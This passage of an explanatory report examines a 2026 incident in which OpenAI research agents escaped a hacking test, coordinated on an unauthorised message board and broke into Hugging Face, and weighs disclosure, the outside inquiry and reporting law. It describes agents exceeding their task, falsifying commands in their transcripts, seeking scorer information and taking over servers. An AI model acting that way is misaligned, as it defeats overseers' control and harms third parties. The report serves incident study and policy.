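2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a fix.
3. The maker releases the fix and publishes a short record with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw.
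4. Once customers have had time to install the fix, the finder may publish the details.

The finder often sets a deadline, commonly 90 days, and publishes after that even if the maker has done nothing.

OpenAI first reported a flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's package-server software, on 6 July 2026, and reported more flaws after the attack. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the company released a fix, protected its cloud customers automatically and told customers who run Artifactory on their own machines to upgrade. JFrog assigns CVE numbers for its own products. Several CVE records appeared on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report, and at least three of them name OpenAI researchers as the reporters, according to *Before the Hugging Face Breach*.

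The records contain little detail. *CVE-2026-65618* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), explains in one sentence that an attacker could make unauthorised requests from the server, and rates the flaw as medium severity. That is enough for a customer to judge the urgency, but not enough for someone to copy the attack. *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026), from the Dutch national cyber centre (NCSC), also relays the warning and links to OpenAI's account of the attack.

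At first neither company confirmed which of the recorded flaws the agents had used. Customers who could upgrade at once had little need for this information, but those checking for past break-ins would have wanted it. In August OpenAI gave the number of one flaw, which the agents had used against OpenAI's own package server. That flaw played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

JFrog is proud of the speed of the response and says that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event", but it does not date that event. If it means the server outage of 4 July, "fully patched" covered only the flaws the companies knew about, because the agents got back onto the internet through another flaw on 8 July. The quick fix was still useful, but OpenAI also needed to find out what else its agents could do.

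Private disclosure works best when few people know about a flaw. In this case the agents had put attack material for Artifactory in a publicly accessible account, so an outsider could have found it before JFrog's customers had a fix. That is a good reason to set a deadline much shorter than 90 days when an agent has already used the flaw.

Publishing a fix also has risks, because attackers can study it while customers are still installing it. SecurityWeek reports that attackers began exploiting another Artifactory flaw, which has no known link to OpenAI's reports, days after its public disclosure. CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

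### Warning other developers

JFrog's fix protects other users of Artifactory, but it doesn't warn other developers that their agents may turn a shared server into a message board. One channel for such warnings is the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of information that members share:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, such as jailbreaks or ways to poison training data;
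- threats, such as technical traces of people trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or advanced hacking.

The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Members can therefore exchange early warnings without filing a formal report, but outsiders can't see what they share or how quickly.

A control incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds. The agents' message board involved both a tendency of the models and a weakness in the server, and it was not an outside threat. A developer could describe it as either a tendency or a weakness, but a category for unexpected agent behaviour would make it harder to overlook. Anthropic began searching its transcripts two days after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. A private warning after OpenAI's June alert might have started that search weeks earlier.

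#### Flaw reports from outside researchers

People outside the companies also find problems, and they have fewer ways to report them. In 2023 researchers made ChatGPT output pieces of its training data, including personal contact details, by asking it to repeat one word forever. They reported the problem to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. But a researcher who finds the same weakness in five companies' models may have to work out five different reporting procedures, and some companies accept reports only about conventional security flaws.

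*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more consistent system for reporting flaws, with three parts. Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and fill in a standard form with details such as the system's version, the time, a description of the flaw and the policy it violates. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and give researchers legal protection. A coordination centre would then pass each report to everyone whose systems might have the flaw.

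The third part matters most for problems that several models share, because a report to one developer helps only that developer's users. It would also create a central collection of working jailbreaks that would attract thieves, so the centre would have to limit who can see the full details. Developers might also receive many reports they can't reproduce, because a model's answers vary so much, though the standard form should help.

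### Three companies' public accounts

OpenAI and Hugging Face described the same attack from opposite sides, and Anthropic described break-ins by its own models. As the victim, Hugging Face had less reason to play down what the agents did, but it also had its own weaknesses to explain.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronology | No dates for the attack in July; times to the minute in August | Exact days for detection and notice, but mostly months for the break-ins | A weekend in the first notice; exact times 11 days later |
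| Harm | Unspecified "secret information" in July; a detailed list in August | Listed for each case, without naming victims; deleted records missing at first | Kinds of data at first, then specific datasets |
| Verbatim evidence | Almost none of the agents' reasoning | Short quotations from transcripts | Examples of the agents' commands |
| Cause | Impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents | A faulty test environment, then also recklessness and biased reasoning | Weaknesses in its own systems and a huge number of attempts |
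| Admitted errors | Some early signals could have led to an earlier response | Unnoticed internet access and overconfident claims about Claude's beliefs | Unsafe data processing, overly broad access and long-lived credentials |
| Later corrections | Dated updates above the original text | New posts that revise the earlier ones | Changed wording within the text |

#### Chronology and harm

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI's first post did not disclose what data the agents had reached, how long they had had access or which software they had exploited. The Record also found that OpenAI and Hugging Face described materially different attacks. OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Both were partly right, since the agents used exposed logins to upload the datasets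 that exploited Hugging Face's systems.

A week later OpenAI published seven bullet points on the same attack, while Hugging Face's timeline ran to 23 pages when a Fortune reporter printed it. When pressed for more detail, OpenAI promised a full account after its internal review. It gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference in early August and published its technical report on 26 August.

Even the detailed accounts differ on timing. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's account, the agents ran their first recovered command with full control of the outside machine at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts the first command of any kind on that machine at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. The earlier time is plausible, because OpenAI's table shows an agent sharing instructions for attacking the machine at 03:32. The companies may have had different logs.

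The extent of the harm is also hard to determine. Hugging Face counts five customer datasets, while OpenAI describes individual thefts, including a 731-megabyte private file and ten protected rows from an evaluation dataset. It is unclear whether all of these came from the five datasets. A joint list of affected files would have helped their owners more than two separate accounts.

#### Verbatim evidence

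Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains essentially no direct quotations of the models' reasoning and no reasoning from employees. OpenAI had limited the report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It had also given METR and Redwood Research access to records, and their account quotes the agents. This largely answers the complaint about the models, but the staff's reasons for letting the test continue on 27 June remain unpublished.

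Hugging Face shows representative commands as the agents ran them. In its interactive replay of the attack, it removed or disguised live credentials, internal machine names and indicators of compromise. The account is less useful to defenders without those indicators. Critics made the same complaint about Anthropic's GTG-1002 report.

The 510 recovered files provide a partial check that doesn't depend on either company. They were uploaded between 17:01 on 11 July and 01:38 on 12 July, which fits the August accounts well. The uploads began about an hour after the agents' first command on a production server and ended within minutes of when Wijk and colleagues say many agents stopped. But they cover less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours.

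#### Admitted errors and corrections

A company can mislead readers with statements that are literally true. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team had noticed strange activity on OpenAI's server, but only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and needed Hugging Face's help to connect the two.

OpenAI also said in its July update that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later it disclosed that one of the models that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July came from the same family as Astra, its next release. Mowshowitz considers this one of the two important revelations in the August report. OpenAI points out that the model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. The July and August statements can both be true, but a customer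 waiting for Astra would have wanted to know about the related model in July.

Hugging Face was more specific about its mistakes than OpenAI, and listed familiar weaknesses that a capable human attacker could also have exploited. It was less open about a change to its timeline. In the version skybrian quotes, Hugging Face said the only customer content accessed was benchmark solutions in five datasets. By 3 August, when Schneier quoted the passage, Hugging Face had changed it to say only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the benchmarks. The new wording is more careful, because a name doesn't prove what a file contains. The timeline's page links to its source file on GitHub, where readers can look up earlier versions, but few will think to check.

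OpenAI's dated updates are easier to follow, although the original text below the correction still contains the phrase "pre-release model". Anthropic made the most substantial correction of the three, since it withdrew its first explanation and said what was wrong with it. A reader who finds only Anthropic's July post could still believe the old explanation, so a company that publishes a new account should also add a prominent note to the old one.

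### When delay or omission is reasonable

The best reason to withhold details of an incident is that a flaw is still unpatched. OpenAI left Artifactory's name out of its 21 July post and added it on 28 July, the day after JFrog announced the fix. Naming it sooner would have shown attackers where to look. But an unpatched flaw justifies withholding only the software's name and the method of attack, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI said nothing about how long the agents had been inside Hugging Face.

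Police sometimes ask a victim to keep quiet so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence. Hugging Face had reported the attack before anyone knew who was responsible, and The Record wrote that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. If the "attacker" turns out to be a developer's own agents, keeping quiet does little to protect the evidence, because the developer already has it. The developer may still fear prosecution. Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. That fear might lead a company to say less, but it isn't a good reason for victims to wait.

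Privacy is a good reason to leave out names, messages and the contents of records, but not normally the number of people affected or the type of data. OpenAI may have had good reasons not to name the storage company, but that company's other customers can't tell that the report concerns a service they use.

Companies also delay because they don't yet know enough. The Frontier Model Forum warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and Anthropic's mistaken first explanation shows that an early account can be wrong. Hugging Face found a better compromise in its first notice, giving useful advice and stating plainly what it didn't yet know. Embarrassment, a planned product launch or the hope that nobody will notice can't justify a delay.

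The good reasons to delay telling the public about an incident usually don't apply to telling the victim. A developer can privately tell a company which password to change long before publishing the method of attack.

### Public incident databases

Company accounts are scattered across blogs, and each company decides what to include. Public databases collect these accounts and news reports in one place. Anyone can submit a published report to the AI Incident Database. Its editors check that the report describes harm or near harm involving an AI system, then attach it to an existing incident or create a new one, so hundreds of articles about Hugging Face can count as one incident. The OECD's monitor instead uses software to find and group news stories, which is faster but more likely to count an event twice or get its details wrong.

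Both depend on published information. In 2024 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, started a scheme in which organisations submit incident reports directly and receive anonymised reports from others. It could capture events that never reach the news, but submission is voluntary and the public can't see most of the reports.

Published incidents are a biased sample. An incident is more likely to be published if somebody noticed it, if it involves a famous company or if it makes a good story. A false murder tip is easy to explain to readers, whereas an agent that quietly reads a supplier's files may never get an article. English-language sources also tend to cover incidents better than other sources do.

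Delayed disclosure also makes incidents harder to count and date. The January 2026 break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 became public in September, so a search in August would have missed it, and a chart arranged by publication date would show it in September instead of January.

Databases are more useful for finding examples. An engineer who wants to know how agents have escaped from test environments can search for similar cases and follow the links to the original accounts. The latest version of each account is worth checking, since a database entry based on the first news reports may still contain an explanation that the company has withdrawn.

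## Finding the cause

Anthropic could correct its first explanation of its agents' break-ins because it still had the models and could rerun them under different conditions. Without such tests, investigators can easily stop at the first fault they find, such as an open network connection, and never ask why the agent used it.

A root cause is a condition that, if someone had changed it, would have prevented the incident or made it much less likely. One incident can have several. To find them, investigators have to answer five questions, which need different evidence:

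1. What happened? Computer logs and the victim's records usually answer this.
2. Which conditions allowed it? The evidence is in permissions, network settings and the list of safeguards that were off.
3. Why did the model act as it did? Investigators need its transcripts and, ideally, the chance to run it again.
4. Did training produce the tendency? This takes training records and earlier versions of the model.
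5. Why did people miss it? Alerts, staff messages and interviews can show who knew what.

A good computer security team can answer the first two questions and much of the fifth. The third and fourth require people who study how models behave, and if the model is closed, those people also need the developer's cooperation.

### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. METR wants developers to log cases in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, independent researchers would ideally lead these inquiries, or at least review them thoroughly.

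METR's first group of questions concerns the behaviour itself:

- which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards;
- how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident;
- whether it tried to deceive people, or colluded with other copies;
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances.

The second group of questions is about causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably work.

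METR says that to answer these questions, outsiders need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They also need complete transcripts or the original environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar events. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

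An ablation is the most direct test of a training cause, but it means training a model again. A developer might repeat only the last stage of training, or use a smaller model, to save money. The result would then be less conclusive. For example, a smaller model may never have shown the behaviour.

METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner. It is an obvious candidate to run these inquiries, so it has some stake in the proposal. But a developer's own staff would need much the same evidence to answer the same questions.

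### Six days at OpenAI

The first big test of the idea began almost immediately, when OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, and they spent six days on site in total.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so in practice the inquiry covered one week of agent activity. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

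The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things. It also left out OpenAI's own investigation, safeguards and planned fixes. The researchers could therefore work on the first three of the five questions above, but not on training or on why staff had let the test continue.

They couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers had no access. This was a sensible way to contain the model, but it also ruled out the best test of why the agents had acted as they did. OpenAI could perhaps have kept the model contained and still allowed that test by letting a small team run it in an isolated environment.

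#### How complete the records were

Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and soon had about 285. After the second visit, OpenAI estimated that this set contained only about 30 percent of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The team already had some of these. The final collection contained about 1,300 transcripts.

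To check for gaps, the team had AI agents trace 100 randomly chosen messages back to their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, and failed to trace one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their collection produced "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. This check is far better than most incident reports offer, but "well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true gap of about 5 percent.

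The extra visits changed the findings. The team did not learn until the third visit that agents had falsified commands in their own transcripts. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, it would have missed this, and readers could not have known that anything was missing.

### Using one of the models to read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Three people couldn't read them in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided free use of the model, which the team estimated was worth about $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check fully.

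Sol was also the model behind about 5 percent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues describe three problems with relying on it:

- It made mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.
- It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and labelled it as diagnostics. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.
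- It could have lied. The team noticed no lies, but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

In a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, Wijk said the main problem was that the model was "very credulous". Greenblatt called the AI readers "a little bit sloppy". The team is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can check by hand, but says a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI.

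A model from another developer would have been less likely to favor Sol, though it might have accepted unsupported claims just as readily. OpenAI would also have had to share confidential transcripts with a competitor, unless the team ran an open-weight model on OpenAI's own machines.

#### Which findings are well supported

The weaknesses of the AI readers affect some findings much more than others. People could inspect a message or a false command directly, but they had to rely on the AI readers for any finding that something was rare.

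| Finding | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board | The messages themselves, traced to their authors | Strong |
| Agents falsified commands in their transcripts | Visible mismatches in at least 96 transcripts | Strong; the number is a minimum |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | Sol's classification of the full collection | Good as an estimate |
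| Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task | Written reasoning from several agents, and a check of 10 to 30 transcripts | Strong that some did; weaker on how many |
| Agents mainly wanted information about the scorer | Sol's labels for 100 agents, which the team had no time to inspect closely | Moderate |
| The group achieved things that no single agent could have | The team's judgement, with no comparison runs | Moderate for some tasks, weak for others |
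| Agents rarely tried to hide from people | Sol found few examples | Weak |

Sol detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of the 100 agents, and an interest in task solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. Most agents apparently had both motives, so OpenAI's explanation that they were looking for solutions is incomplete rather than wrong.

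The last finding is weak because it depends on what Sol did not find, and an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified commands. The team also found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried. This is worrying, but a credulous reader could have overlooked some attempts.

### The complaint about OpenAI's terms

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the inquiry, limited it to a week and allowed the researchers only a few days in its offices. Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was on the inquiry team. He said that the inquiry covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He considers the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

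OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported the publication of their report. It said the collaboration "sets an important precedent" and that it would use what it had learned to better support future investigations. This is a fair answer to the concern that OpenAI hid the incident from outsiders, but it doesn't explain why the inquiry had to stop at 13 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private version had more than 100. The team could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and wrote that it had not, except where noted in the report. This gives readers some protection, because a company that deleted an embarrassing conclusion would risk the team disclosing the deletion.

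Outside investigators also face a subtler pressure because they need companies to grant access in future. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report differs from OpenAI's on what the agents wanted, which suggests that they were free to disagree, though they had much less freedom to choose what to investigate.

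### What written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because it records what the model had noticed at the time. The agents in this case were unusually candid in their reasoning. They planned how to falsify their transcripts, apparently without expecting the scorer to read the plans. OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning, which removes one incentive for a model to write what a grader wants to see.

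A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its action. Developers mostly reward models for results, and a model can reach a result without writing down everything that influenced it. A habit learned in training may never appear in the reasoning. A stated reason can also be an excuse for something the model would have done anyway.

One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued with the words "task impossible, peers doing it". This suggests two possible causes, the impossible task and the example of other agents. Investigators could test both with reruns like Anthropic's. Suppose they ran 100 copies under each of four conditions and counted how many joined the attack. The figures here are invented:

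| | Agent sees other agents' messages | Agent doesn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | 40 | 12 |
| Solvable task | 9 | 1 |

These results would support both stated reasons. Hiding the messages cuts the number of attacks from 40 to 12, and making the task solvable cuts it from 40 to 9. The two conditions also have a much larger effect together than separately. Compared with the one attack that occurs when the task is solvable and the messages are hidden, the impossible task alone adds 11 attacks and the messages alone add 8, but the combination adds 39.

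If all four numbers had been near 40, the stated reasons would have looked like excuses, and the investigators would have had to look for the cause elsewhere, perhaps in training.

Reruns have limits too. If a behaviour appears in 12 of 100 reruns, its true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 20 percent, so small differences between results are weak evidence. A model may also behave better if it detects that it is being tested. Recreating 1,200 agents that influence one another would be very expensive, though investigators could restart a single agent with a saved copy of the messages it had read.

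The effort can still be worthwhile. Anthropic's reruns cast doubt on the written reason its internal research model had given for stopping its attack.

### When both the setup and the model are to blame

An incident can be both a "misconfiguration" and "model behaviour", though companies and their critics often argue over which it was. The Hugging Face incident involved both, and OpenAI itself lists reduced safeguards, weaknesses in shared infrastructure and actions that were misaligned with the assigned tasks.

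The test setup contributed to the incident. The hacking test's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents given these impossible tasks looked for other versions of the software, which led them to the shared package server. Some agents also had budgets that let them work for days. The same agents could not have reached Hugging Face if the server had been properly sealed.

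The model's behaviour was as necessary to the escape as the flaw in the server. The best evidence is that agents soon got out again after OpenAI rebuilt the server but kept the same research model. The new server had another flaw, but the agents still had to decide to exploit it.

The shared environment didn't force every agent to behave in the same way. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

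Removing either cause could have prevented the attack, so dividing the blame by percentage makes little sense. Comparing what each repair would protect is more useful. Better isolation works quickly and covers every model in that environment. A change in training takes longer, but it stays with the model when a customer connects it to a badly configured system. A developer that blames only weak isolation may ship a model with the same tendency to its customers.

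### Who investigates

Three kinds of investigator worked on the Hugging Face incident: OpenAI's staff, outside advisers and invited researchers. The staff reconstructed the events, and in July OpenAI said it would take the results to two of its safety committees. OpenAI also engaged the outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The invited researchers were Wijk and colleagues. A public investigation board, like those that examine air accidents, would be a fourth kind of investigator.

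| Investigator | Access | Independence | Speed | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything it has kept, including training records and staff | None | Can start within hours | The company decides |
| A retained security firm | What the client provides; usually strongest on networks and logs | Outside staff, but the client pays and sets the task | Days to weeks | Usually the client decides |
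| Invited researchers | What the developer agrees to show | Their own conclusions, within an agreed scope | Weeks; four at OpenAI, from agreement to report | Their own report, possibly with redactions |
| A public board | Potentially broad, if the law lets it demand evidence | Independent of the company, but not of government | Often a year or more | Normally a public report |

The developer has to start the investigation, because evidence disappears and victims need help, but it is the worst placed to judge its own staff. A security firm can confirm how an agent moved through a network, but may have little experience in working out why the model acted as it did. Invited researchers can help explain the model's behavior if the developer gives them access to the model and enough time.

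A public board can keep pressing a company for answers after the company would prefer to stop. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022, examined a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft had published a likely cause, then told the board that this explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. But the board had no power to compel evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were working on another case.

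Developers worry that outsiders will expose their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute points out that inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison gives good reason to doubt that secrecy makes outside inquiries impossible. But giving outsiders access does carry a security risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

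OpenAI limited this risk by letting the team study the records only in its offices. The researchers did part of their writing elsewhere and could not always go back to the evidence. In one case they describe an agent under pressure to sacrifice its own task for the group, but they could not confirm whether it did. A secure connection to the records while writing would have let them check.

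## What current rules miss and how they could change

No American law required OpenAI to let outside researchers study the Hugging Face intrusion, and California officials say the state's AI law did not require the company to report it either. Other well-known incidents also fall outside the definitions in the mandatory rules.

### Five events and three definitions

The table applies California's definition of a critical safety incident (from SB 53), the EU's definition of a serious incident and the federal agencies' definition of a control incident. It applies each one as if the rule had been in force at the time and had covered the place and company involved. The words in quotation marks matter most to the result.

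| Event | California's SB 53 | EU serious incident | Federal control incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Uncertain, probably no: it may not show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Uncertain: the damage may or may not be "serious harm to property" | Yes: "significant uninstructed actions" |
| Outage of OpenAI's package server on 4 July | Probably no: nobody was hurt, and a takeover need not involve "deceptive techniques" | Probably no: OpenAI rebuilt the server within two days | Yes: agents had taken administrator control and so defeated "security measures" |
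| False tip to Philadelphia police | No: the tip could have deceived the police, but not "the frontier developer" | No: no harm followed | Probably yes: the limit was "implicit", but the action may not be "significant" |
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | No: no known injury, and it was the attackers who deceived the model | Uncertain: stolen personal data could mean a breach of fundamental rights | No: an "adversarial source" directed the agents |
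| Deletion of SaaStr's database | No: no "bodily injury" | Probably no: the customer recovered the data | Yes: the agent broke an "explicit" freeze |

None of the five events clearly meets either of the definitions that make reporting compulsory. Four meet or probably meet the federal definition, but reporting under it is voluntary. The five events aren't a representative sample. A loss of control that killed someone would meet both compulsory-reporting definitions.

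It is unclear whether the Hugging Face incident met the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because the Act doesn't specify how much damage is "serious". GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities, but a company may send a notice out of caution, so the notice doesn't prove that the incident qualified.

The outage would have been an operational failure if the agents had only overloaded the server through permitted use. It counts as part of a control incident because of the takeover. OpenAI's staff discovered the full extent of the takeover only when they investigated the outage.

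### Why the Hugging Face case fell short in California

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested the intrusion against SB 53 soon after OpenAI disclosed it. The intrusion had not caused the kinds of harm that most of the law requires, so only the category for deception could apply. It has three conditions:

- The model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena considered this arguable, because public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts.
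- This happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. They thought this was arguably true, since the test was meant to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment.
- The deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. They found this the hardest condition to satisfy, because the incident caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

The evidence on the first condition has since strengthened. On 26 August the outside researchers reported that agents had falsified commands in their own transcripts. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, had already told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

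The later finding may not change the answer, because the false commands were small tests and the state would still have to connect them to the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. A lawyer could try, since many people download software from Hugging Face and the agents proposed a change to its code. But a developer with 15 days to report shouldn't have to settle that argument first.

A spokesperson for the Office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the law should exclude this incident. The high threshold was partly a political choice. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, lawmakers weakened a provision on hacking so that companies have to report hacks only when physical harm occurs.

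Arnold and Llerena object that a report sent after a mass-casualty event gives the government little new information. They also point out that a developer often needs an investigation to establish whether a model deceived it, but the report is meant to prompt that investigation.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for a stronger SB 53.

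### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations on 18 September 2026. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies, government testers and the developers' own posts, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

#### Near misses

GovAI proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses. OpenAI's agents took control of the package server about two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, and an authority that knew this could have asked why the tests were continuing. Developers and authorities would need more staff to handle the extra reports. The main difficulty is that "near miss" is vague enough to include almost any failed command. A list of specific events, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed test, would be easier to apply.

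#### Training, evaluation and internal use

Delaney notes in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before release. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover incidents during this period. SB 53 can already apply to internal models, so the change would matter most in the EU, where the AI Act excludes some research. Developers would have to monitor research runs as carefully as their products, which would be expensive.

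Another possible objection is that a dangerous-capability test is supposed to produce alarming behaviour. This justifies exempting cases where a model hacks its assigned target, but not cases where it leaves the test environment. Delaney proposes a single standard for reporting the risks of internal use under the Californian, New York and EU rules, so that developers don't have to do the same work three times.

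#### Independent investigations

Incidents and near misses that are serious enough would lead to an independent investigation. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI set the limits of the outside inquiry. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but hardly addressed the company's organisational failures. A compulsory inquiry could examine those failures too. It would need investigators who understand both hacking and model behaviour, and there may not be enough of them. It could also distract engineers who are still containing the incident, so the law would have to let urgent repairs come first.

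#### Agent attribution

GovAI calls for more reliable ways to establish whose agent did something. Hugging Face did not know for several days who had attacked it. Each agent could carry a signed identifier that websites can check, though website owners would have to install the checks and users might lose some privacy. An escaped agent using a stolen password is unlikely to present its identifier, so this method would have worked better for the visa forms than for the Hugging Face intrusion. For escaped agents, it might help more if developers kept a searchable record of their outgoing traffic and answered victims' queries quickly.

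#### Data that developers must keep

A fixed list of records that developers must keep would stop them from deleting evidence before anyone discovers an incident. Storing these records costs money and, more seriously, puts users' privacy at risk. The law could require developers to keep test transcripts for longer than customers' conversations, because tests contain less personal material and most of the known break-ins happened during them.

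#### Follow-up

Developers would have to plan repairs, an authority would check that developers made them, and other companies would learn the lessons. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows why this is useful, because the company rebuilt the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour. An authority needs technical staff to judge repairs. Without them, it may approve repairs based on paperwork alone. Developers may also resist telling competitors about their own weaknesses, though they can usually share the lesson without revealing how they train their models.

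GovAI's remaining recommendation, to try out safe harbours, depends on whether lawmakers can protect candid reports without excusing the conduct they describe.

The first two changes would probably make the Hugging Face intrusion and the server takeover reportable in both California and the EU. They would be less likely to cover the deletion of SaaStr's database, because laws aimed at frontier developers may not apply to Replit, the company that sold the agent.

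### Smaller companies and open models

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the risk posed by an agent built on it. They would instead consider how independently the agent acts, where it works and which tools it has. An agent built on a smaller model can do more damage with access to a payroll system than a frontier model that can only chat.

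They also want reports from the whole supply chain, because a law that covers only developers will miss incidents with open-weight models that customers run themselves. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in June 2026 that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that an open-weight model, Kimi K3, also escaped its test environment, though it did not enter anyone else's site.

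A duty on every company that uses an AI agent could affect a very large number of businesses, including many small ones with no security staff. Matias and Zhang report that developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. Autonomy is also harder to measure than computing power, because a developer can count training operations, but two lawyers might disagree about how independent an agent is.

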